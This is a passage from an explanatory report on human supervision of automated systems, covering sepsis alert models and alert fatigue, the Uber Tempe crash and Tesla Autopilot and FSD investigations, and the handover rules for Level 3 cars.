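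| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Staff receive 181 alerts for 23 true cases, or about eight for each. The general formula is:

alerts per true case = 1 + (false-alarm rate ÷ sensitivity) × (patients without sepsis ÷ patients with sepsis)

Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 13 to one, so even a moderate false-alarm rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. On a ward where only 3.5% of patients develop sepsis, the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would mean about 15 alerts per true case. Doubling the sensitivity to 66% on the original ward would cut the number of alerts per true case from eight to between four and five, but slightly raise the total staff have to handle, from 181 to 204.

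If checking each alert took ten minutes (an invented figure), checking all 181 would take 30 hours, or about 80 minutes for each patient with sepsis. This overstates the benefit, because clinicians will have noticed some of these patients themselves. In Michigan, the model detected 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. At that rate, the alerts in the example could speed up treatment for about five patients, with six hours of checking for each. Six hours would be well spent if it saved a life, but a nurse has to find the time during a shift in which other patients need medicines and some may be getting worse for reasons unrelated to sepsis.

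Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after seeing many that were false or unhelpful. A nurse who dismissed every sepsis alert without looking would be right 87% of the time, and on most days this would seem harmless. Dismissing any single alert may be reasonable at that rate, but a nurse who dismisses them all will miss all 23 patients whom the model found. An alert is also most valuable when a patient does not yet look septic, which is when it looks most like a false alarm.

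The main danger with sepsis alerts is that staff stop paying attention to them, whereas radiologists can rely on AI too much. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this as much to fatigue and workload as to the model. Staff also have less time than radiologists to correct a mistake. A radiologist can take a doubtful scan to a consensus meeting, but an alert that a nurse dismisses at eight in the evening may be of little use by midnight.

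### Epic's second version

In 2022, Epic released a new model that replaces the fixed weights with a large set of decision trees. Each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Epic also used the Sepsis-3 definition to train it, an international clinical standard based on organ dysfunction and suspected infection.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems while the old version ran silently in the background. The new model did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It still performed well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in suspected sepsis). When it was right, it was typically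 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of clinicians, depending on the site.

The number of alerts remained a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis, counting each patient once. Because the software keeps recalculating, a patient can trigger many alerts, and staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 of them for each case that began within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can block repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

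The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The new model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases had already met the criteria by then. The researchers excluded these cases.

The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high. The alerts were live, and Sepsis-3 counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore make the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis, and the alert more likely to be scored as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch. They did not test whether the new model saves lives. As of August 2025, Epic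 said 731 hospitals were using the new model and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

### TREWS and the clinicians who answered

Staff do respond to some sepsis alerts. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) and introduced it in five hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington. When TREWS raises an alert, a clinician can open a page showing its analysis and record whether they think the patient has sepsis. Between April 2018 and March 2020, clinicians did so for 89% of the patients with an alert, and for 73% within three hours.

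One likely reason is that there were fewer alerts to answer. TREWS flagged 6.7% of patients, including 82% of those with sepsis, which is about four flagged patients for each one who had it. The comparison with Epic's first version is not exact, because the TREWS count appears to include some patients whose doctors had already ordered antibiotics. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives more credit to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design the system around their work. Both explanations are plausible, and comparing two systems in different hospitals cannot show how much each one matters.

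In the Johns Hopkins data, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if there had been many in the previous 24 hours. They evaluated alerts within three hours for 2,463 patients with sepsis who went on to have a substantial course of antibiotics. They dismissed 712 of those alerts, or 29%. Dismissals were more common on evening and night shifts, and for patients who lacked the key symptoms of sepsis, for whom an early warning could be most useful.

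### Did the alerts save lives?

The best-known result for TREWS concerns 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for severity and other differences, the researchers found that patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours had an 18.7% lower risk of dying in hospital, an absolute difference of 3.3 percentage points. Their median time to the first antibiotic order was also almost two hours shorter.

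All these patients had an alert, so the study compares prompt responses with slow ones, not having an alert with having none. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of confounding, because clinicians may respond faster when a patient is more clearly infected or when a shift has enough staff. A well-staffed shift might save more patients whether or not an alert appeared. A doctor who had already recognised sepsis would also find the alert easy to confirm, and the patient's survival would then count as evidence for the alert.

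Researchers can adjust for the severity recorded in patients' charts, but not for everything a doctor sees at the bedside. The bias could also run the other way in places, since the sickest patients may get the most prompt attention. So the 18.7% may overstate or understate the effect of TREWS. In May 2026, HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared TREWS and that, according to Johns Hopkins, it had "reduced deaths by nearly 20%" in dozens of hospitals. If that figure rests on comparisons like this one, "reduced" is too strong.

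A better test would randomize who sees the alert. The SCREEN trial, which Yaseen Arabi and colleagues published in 2025, did this on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia, though its alert used a simple rule instead of machine learning. The alert fired when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. At first it ran silently on every ward. The researchers then made it visible on one group of wards after another, in random order.

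In the trial, 3.2% of patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards with silent alerts. But after adjustment, the risk was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The adjustment is necessary because the visible alerts came later, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when more patients arrived with COVID-19 or weakened immune systems. The estimated benefit therefore depends on how well the statistical model accounts for the pandemic. Critical Care Reviews, which appraises intensive care trials, rates the trial's internal validity as moderate, partly for this reason.

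SCREEN also gave staff less freedom to ignore the alert. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required both the bedside nurse and a physician to acknowledge it. Nurses and physicians each did so for about 73% of the patients who triggered a visible alert. An acknowledgement doesn't show that staff acted on the alert, but treatment also changed. Within 12 hours, 14.4% of these patients received intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8% of those whose alert was silent. But after adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts also had 30% higher odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use, and 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment.

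Machine-learning alerts also have some randomised evidence. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes a single-centre trial in Thailand, where 68% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alert, compared with about 60% when they did not. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it does not show that more patients survive.

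A 2026 trial at two US emergency departments used AI to give physicians feedback instead of warnings. A language model reviewed patients' records to check whether their care had met SEP-1, a national quality measure for sepsis treatment. The feedback is meant to improve how physicians treat later patients, so nobody has to drop other work to respond to it. Compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, according to Clairyon (2026), the company that makes the system. Its announcement gives no figures for deaths.

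## Cars that steer while the driver must watch

A Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver remains responsible throughout the trip. If the driver does nothing, the car carries on with whatever it is doing, whereas a patient's treatment stays the same if a doctor dismisses a sepsis alert. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and so is its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also handles junctions and city streets.

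A Level 2 car reverses the order of AI-assisted decision-making, because the car acts first and the driver has to stop or correct it in time. In breast screening, by contrast, nobody recalls a woman until radiologists have made a decision. The driver formally has complete authority, since braking or turning the wheel overrides the software. But to use that authority, the driver has to notice a hazard, realise that the car is not going to deal with it, and act, often within a few seconds. Ordinary driving doesn't involve the second of these steps. A driver who sees a stationary lorry ahead, and knows that the car usually brakes for lorries, may wait to see whether it does, and that wait may take up most of the time available.

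### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car, a modified Volvo, to drive itself on mapped routes, which would have made it Level 4. During testing, though, an operator named Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to watch the road and intervene if needed, as a Level 2 driver must.

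The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
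| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
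| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

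The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The one-second pause was deliberate, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the operator during that second. If the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to make it less severe, and Uber relied on the operator to do so.

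The Volvo came with emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but in a British track test with a dummy, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

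The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Vasquez had looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened. She had already completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little, usually because it rarely fails. In experiments it cites, people were worse at detecting failures when failures were rare, so making a system more reliable can make its supervisor less likely to notice when it does fail.

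Uber had made this more likely by cutting the number of people in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. Its supervisors also rarely watched the video from the cameras that faced the operators. When testing resumed, Uber brought back the second person and installed a camera system that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Investigators found that her phone had been streaming a television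 show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another.

### What regulators found about Autopilot

Tesla's customers do the same monitoring job without a three-week training course. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in 2021 after several Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes. In a 2022 report on 16 such crashes, quoted in TweakTown's *Damning report claims Tesla shuts off Autopilot right before a crash*, NHTSA found that Autopilot gave up control on average less than one second before impact. A driver who had been relying on the car could do almost nothing in that time. The timing does not show that Tesla was trying to hide Autopilot's role.

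The full investigation covered 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sets aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or relevant, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

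For 109 frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19. Investigators also checked how drivers reacted in 135 incidents. In 82%, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

These figures cover only crashes. A driver who notices a hazard and brakes usually avoids a crash, so the figures cannot show how often drivers fail to monitor or whether Autopilot raises the crash rate. They do show that Tesla's checks on drivers were inadequate, because drivers who had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged still crashed without reacting.

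NHTSA blamed the design as well as the drivers. Compared with similar systems from other makers, Autopilot had weak checks on drivers' attention and unusually few limits on its operation. It also resisted small steering corrections and then switched its steering off, whereas other systems let the driver steer briefly and then resumed. Drivers who learn this have a reason not to touch the wheel. In another 111 crashes, drivers appear to have cancelled the steering by accident while the speed control stayed on. Most of those NHTSA analysed in detail happened within five seconds of the override. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

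In December 2023, Tesla recalled every US car with Autopilot, about 2.03 million, and issued a software update with stronger warnings. Tesla accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls may be insufficient in certain circumstances for a system that drivers must supervise constantly. NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024 but opened a new one into whether the update worked, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*.

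Courts have reached different conclusions about who is responsible for crashes. After a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in 2019 and killed two people, prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter. In another 2019 crash, George McGee was reaching for his dropped phone when his Tesla drove off the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had overridden the speed control by pressing the accelerator. The verdict shows that the maker can be liable, at least in a civil case, even when the driver has a legal duty to watch.

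### How a car checks its driver

The older method of driver monitoring measures the slight turning force, or torque, that a driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. The car gives a warning if it detects none for a while. Torque is a poor measure of attention because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and an attentive driver whose hands are still may get a warning.

Newer cars use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes and estimate where the driver is looking. If the driver looks away for too long, the car shows a message, then adds sounds or vibration. If the driver still does not respond, it may slow to a stop. Many systems also lock drivers out of automated steering if they repeatedly ignore warnings.

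UN Regulation 171, which came into force in 2024, makes much of this compulsory for Level 2 systems in the EU and other places that apply it. The car must check that the driver is engaged, and above 10 km/h it must warn the driver after at most five seconds of looking away. The warnings must escalate, and if the driver still doesn't respond, the car must stop safely. The regulation also forbids manufacturers from misleading customers about what the system can do.

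In five seconds, a car covers about 70 metres at 50 km/h and 180 metres at 130 km/h. Vasquez's last look down in Tempe lasted about five seconds, so a warning at the five-second legal limit would have come at roughly the moment she looked up. The rule might still have helped, because it would have triggered a warning during her 26.5-second look on the first lap, and that perhaps would have changed how she behaved on the second.

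A harder problem is that a driver can watch the road without being ready to act. In experiments published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to respond to an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle, and many had expected the car to respond to it.

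A 2024 study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety suggests that drivers also adapt to the monitoring. It followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. As they gained experience, they let fewer warnings escalate, but they did not become more attentive. They learned to respond to the reminder quickly and then went back to what they had been doing. The car monitored them through torque on the steering wheel, and a camera might have made this behavior harder.

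Both studies are small, and a test track with one staged failure may exaggerate the danger. Neither study justifies leaving out driver monitoring, since a driver looking at a phone is even less likely to notice the obstacle. But a gaze camera can only show that the driver is looking in the right direction, not whether the driver expects to have to brake.

### Supervised Full Self-Driving in late 2026

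Drivers using FSD must be just as vigilant, in more complicated places. NHTSA had at least two investigations into it open in 2026. One covers 2.9 million vehicles and concerns reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA had received 62 complaints by December 2025 (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. But many of the drivers said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. If so, being ready may not have been enough.

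NHTSA's other investigation, upgraded in March 2026, covers 3.2 million vehicles and concerns whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded its cameras. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that regulators found crashes in which the car did not warn the driver in time. In July, NHTSA also asked Tesla about its marketing claims and a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek.

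Other doubts concern the drivers. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed Californian freeway and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026). If his account is right, the monitoring failed to keep him watching the road. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described cases newly identified in partly redacted federal records.

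Driver assistance needs regulators' approval before it goes on sale in Europe, but not in the US. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026 after 18 months of testing, and other EU countries may recognise that approval individually. Italy became the 12th country to permit the system (Cook, *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote*). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road, and a cabin camera checks that they do.

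The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on one country's approval. Governments have raised narrower complaints. Sweden's transport administration objected to a setting that let drivers tell the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. After talks with Germany, Tesla capped this at 10% and renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Germany's transport minister now backs EU-wide approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*), but France says it will not authorise the system as it stands.

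EU approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. ETSC's *Q&A* (1 December 2026) says a vote may take place on 15 December. If the vote is a rejection, Tesla's Dutch approval would lapse after six months, along with the national approvals based on it, according to the Danish road authority, cited in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*.

### Do supervised systems prevent crashes?

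Tesla argues that a driver with software should be safer than a driver alone, because software does not get tired or look at a phone. To support this, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot technology in the third quarter of 2025, compared with one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it and about one per 702,000 miles for US drivers in general.

Tesla collects the crash data for its own cars, and NHTSA found gaps in that data. Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, and it may miss even a severe crash if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna. Airbags fired in only 18% of the crashes that US police reported in 2021. Comparing airbag crashes in one group of cars with all police-reported crashes in another would therefore make the first group look more than five times safer, even if the two were equally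 safe.

Drivers have also used Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every car has one crash per 3 million miles on motorways and one per million miles elsewhere, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of other miles are on motorways, cars would average one crash per 2.5 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.25 million with it off, so Autopilot would look twice as safe even though it prevented no crashes.

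The comparison with US drivers in general is also flawed because their cars are older on average and many lack automatic emergency braking. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and drivers' ages and found that Autopilot's apparent advantage largely disappeared. American insurance researchers who studied Nissan and BMW cars in 2024 found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, whereas automatic emergency braking has clear benefits. These studies do not show that supervised systems are dangerous, and they provide little evidence about the latest versions of FSD.

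The European evidence is newer but thin. The Dutch authorities said in June 2026 that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents", according to TechCentral.ie. That distance is too short to show much about deaths, because at the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, ordinary drivers would most likely cover it without a fatal crash too. It could show more about minor crashes, depending on what counts as "relevant". In Belgian tests mentioned by Cook, the system sped through 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists illegally. Outsiders cannot easily compare these findings with the Dutch tests because Tesla asked the authorities to keep its safety file sealed, as Popa reports.

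## Cars that hand control back to the driver

Level 3 drivers may look away from the road until the car requests a handover, so they avoid the constant supervision that Level 2 drivers find so difficult. But a driver who has not looked at the road for half an hour may have to start driving again within seconds. Researchers use the term "takeover time" for the time from the car's request until the driver has resumed control.

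The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for these cars. It covers cars that drive themselves on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, mostly motorways. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The current one, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four later supplements up to the end of 2025, and its summaries mention no change to the handover time limits.

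### One handover, step by step

When a driver on a motorway tries to switch the system on at 130 km/h, it activates only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, a self-check finds no faults, the data recorder is working, and the road and weather are suitable. If any of these conditions is no longer met during the trip, the car normally has to request that the driver take over.

The car now does all the driving, including any emergency braking, and keeps checking that the driver could take over. It must have detected at least two signs of this in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and deliberate head movements. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond, it requests a handover within 15 seconds. A driver may therefore read a book but not sleep. The car also requests a handover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second.

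Eventually the car reaches a limit. If it knows about the limit in advance, as with the exit the driver wants to take, it must make the request early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. For roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings that it did not expect, it must make the request as soon as it detects them. The clock then runs as follows:

| Time since the request | What happens | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
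|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car shows a visual signal and adds sound or vibration; its own screens stop showing films and the like | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The warning becomes stronger and must include vibration or a similar physical signal | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, the car starts to stop by itself | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | The car is stationary, if it brakes at 4 m/s² from the tenth second | 524 m |

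A car at 130 km/h travels 36.1 metres per second, so it covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², normally the most the regulation allows for this kind of stop, takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. From 60 km/h, the 10 seconds and the braking together would take about 200 metres. These distances would be shorter if the car slowed down before the 10 seconds ended, which it may do.

During those seconds the car is still driving, so it must brake for a stationary lorry ahead whether or not the driver has looked up. In some Autopilot crashes, by contrast, the system gave up control less than a second before impact. The regulation also forbids the car from switching automatically to Level 2 steering after a handover, since such a switch might leave the driver unsure who is steering.

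If nobody takes over, the car switches on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes while stopping, for example to reach the hard shoulder. A slower system may stop in its lane. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing. After a severe failure, such as a loss of brakes or power, the car may begin stopping immediately, so the driver is not guaranteed the ten seconds to take over.

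### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. These gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The standard deviation across these averages was 1.45 seconds, and times vary more between individual drivers.

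The average time drivers took to retake control ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because the experiments had different requirements. Drivers in the slowest condition saw a one-minute countdown. In the most urgent situations, when a collision was at most eight seconds away or researchers had told drivers to react as fast as possible, they took 2.25 seconds on average. They took 3.95 seconds when no collision was foreseeable or they had at least 15 seconds to spare.

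Drivers with more time seem to use it to check their mirrors and adjust their position before taking over, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. In some of the experiments, drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered too hard, which can be dangerous.

Phones slow drivers' takeover mainly because drivers hold them. In experiments that directly compared handheld and hands-free tasks, holding a device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, also separates the demands of such tasks into visual, auditory, manual and mental ones, since sending a text message and listening to a podcast place different demands on a driver.

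The UN regulation requires the car's own screens to stop showing entertainment when the car issues a takeover request, but this doesn't stop the driver from using a handheld phone. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks where takeovers can be urgent, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option. Such a ban would remove some of Level 3's appeal, which a February 2026 Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE describes in terms of sending a text or working on a laptop.

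The averages may also understate how long drivers take to respond in ordinary use. Many experiments tested the same people repeatedly, and drivers responded about one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. On the other hand, nearly all the experiments used simulators, where drivers may feel less urgency because nobody can get hurt.

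### Why the slowest drivers matter most

An average says little about the chance of a crash. If 999 drivers take over in 3 seconds and one takes 60 seconds because he has fallen asleep, the average is still only 3.06 seconds. Suppose that such a driver really does turn up once in every thousand requests, and that a manufacturer's cars make a million requests a year. A thousand of those requests would then go unanswered for longer than ten seconds. (Both numbers are invented.)

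Zhang and colleagues make the same point, and warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe. They did find that conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread between drivers, so the average gives some indication of how slow the slowest drivers will be. But a driver who is asleep or ill may take far longer than anyone measured in an experiment.

Even awake drivers can take more than ten seconds to take over. In a simulator study that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to respond to takeover requests that came with no emergency or deadline. The slowest might have been faster if they had needed to be, so the study does not show that ten seconds is too short. Zhang and colleagues discuss one earlier review in which less than seven seconds was considered insufficient for a fully distracted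 driver, and another in which ten seconds was judged adequate.

Ten seconds therefore looks reasonable for most people. A longer wait would give more of the slow drivers time to take over, but at 130 km/h the car travels another 36 metres each second beyond a system limit it has already detected. No wait would be long enough for a driver who has lost consciousness, whose safety depends on how well the car can stop by itself.

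### Hands on the wheel

Most of these experiments measure the time from the car's request to take over until the driver turns the wheel or presses a pedal. A common threshold is two degrees of steering or 10% of the brake pedal's travel. This records when the driver starts to act, which may be before they know what needs doing. A driver can turn the wheel within two seconds without having noticed a motorcycle in the next lane or worked out why the car made the request.

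Drivers may spend most of the measured time physically moving. Another study by some of the same researchers found that drivers took longer to move their arms to the controls than to perceive and process the request. Driving well again can take much longer. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering after taking over.

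Under the UN regulation, a driver who responds to the car's request to take over only by holding the wheel does not get control until the car confirms that the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors, or that the driver's head is turned towards the driving task. A driver who steers, or who brakes while holding the wheel, can take over without that confirmation. The car may require more force at the wheel from an inattentive driver, and may suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision.

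Checking the driver's gaze is better than checking hands alone, but the drivers who hit the obstacle in Volvo's test-track experiment were looking at it. A driver who has just looked up from a film also needs time to see what is on the road, but the regulation lets the car hand over control as soon as the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road.

### The retreat of Mercedes, BMW and Stellantis

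Honda leased out the first Level 3 cars in Japan in 2021, but only about a hundred. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada. BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3, an option for its 7 Series.

According to an April 2026 analysis by S&P Global, these systems cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000. Until recently they worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. Traffic there normally moves much faster than that, so the driver could look away mainly in traffic jams. Someone who paid €6,500 and used the system for ten minutes on each of 220 working days a year would get 110 hours of use over three years, at about €59 an hour.

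Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h in Germany, but the restrictions on weather and location remained. National law was another obstacle, because a country that applies the UN regulation still has to permit Level 3 in its own traffic law. S&P Global names only Germany, the Czech Republic and Croatia as having done so.

Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025 because of cost, technical difficulty and doubts about demand. Mercedes had halted Drive Pilot by early 2026, although a spokesperson told Reuters it plans an improved version in a few years. BMW is dropping Personal Pilot from the 7 Series in the 2026 update. In March 2026, BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, but that the company would pursue it if a viable business model emerged.

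Level 3 is also expensive to develop. A motorway system costs up to $1.5 billion, roughly double the cost of a Level 2 system that also works on city streets, according to a McKinsey industry survey cited by TimesLIVE. BMW's Level 2 system already lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h, though they have to keep watching the road. Many customers would probably prefer this to a system that lets them look away only in slow traffic.

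The companies withdrew mostly for commercial reasons, and S&P Global concludes that the early systems worked technically. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that handovers are unsafe, but they don't show that handovers are safe at motorway speeds, because few people bought the systems and most of the driving was slow. A system that works at 130 km/h would be far more useful to customers. But at that speed, if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car travels half a kilometre through fast traffic before it stops. The manufacturer needs better sensors and automatic lane changes to make that acceptable.

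### New plans in the United States and China

Other manufacturers are still planning Level 3 cars. Ford intends to offer eyes-off driving on affordable electric models from 2028. General Motors has announced its own version for the same year, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. Doug Field, who runs Ford's electric vehicle and software work, says in the Reuters report that the technology can immediately save drivers time "in a very affordable way", though Ford has yet to show this with a car on sale.

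China granted its first two conditional approvals for Level 3 models in December 2025. One was for a Changan car in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and the other was for an Arcfox car on certain Beijing roads at up to 80 km/h. Similar restrictions limited demand for Drive Pilot. Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* reports that Volkswagen plans to put Level 3 in customers' cars in China in the second half of 2027.

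China's mandatory national standard for cars with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, will apply to new models from 1 July 2027 and to all models a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human driver, as 蔺 (2026) reports in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*. A Level 3 car must also monitor whether the driver is able to take over, and bring itself to a safe state if the driver doesn't take over. Manufacturers must tell customers what the system can't do and when the driver's role changes. Inspectors will examine the company's safety procedures and its evidence for each model, and independent laboratories will run confirmatory tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

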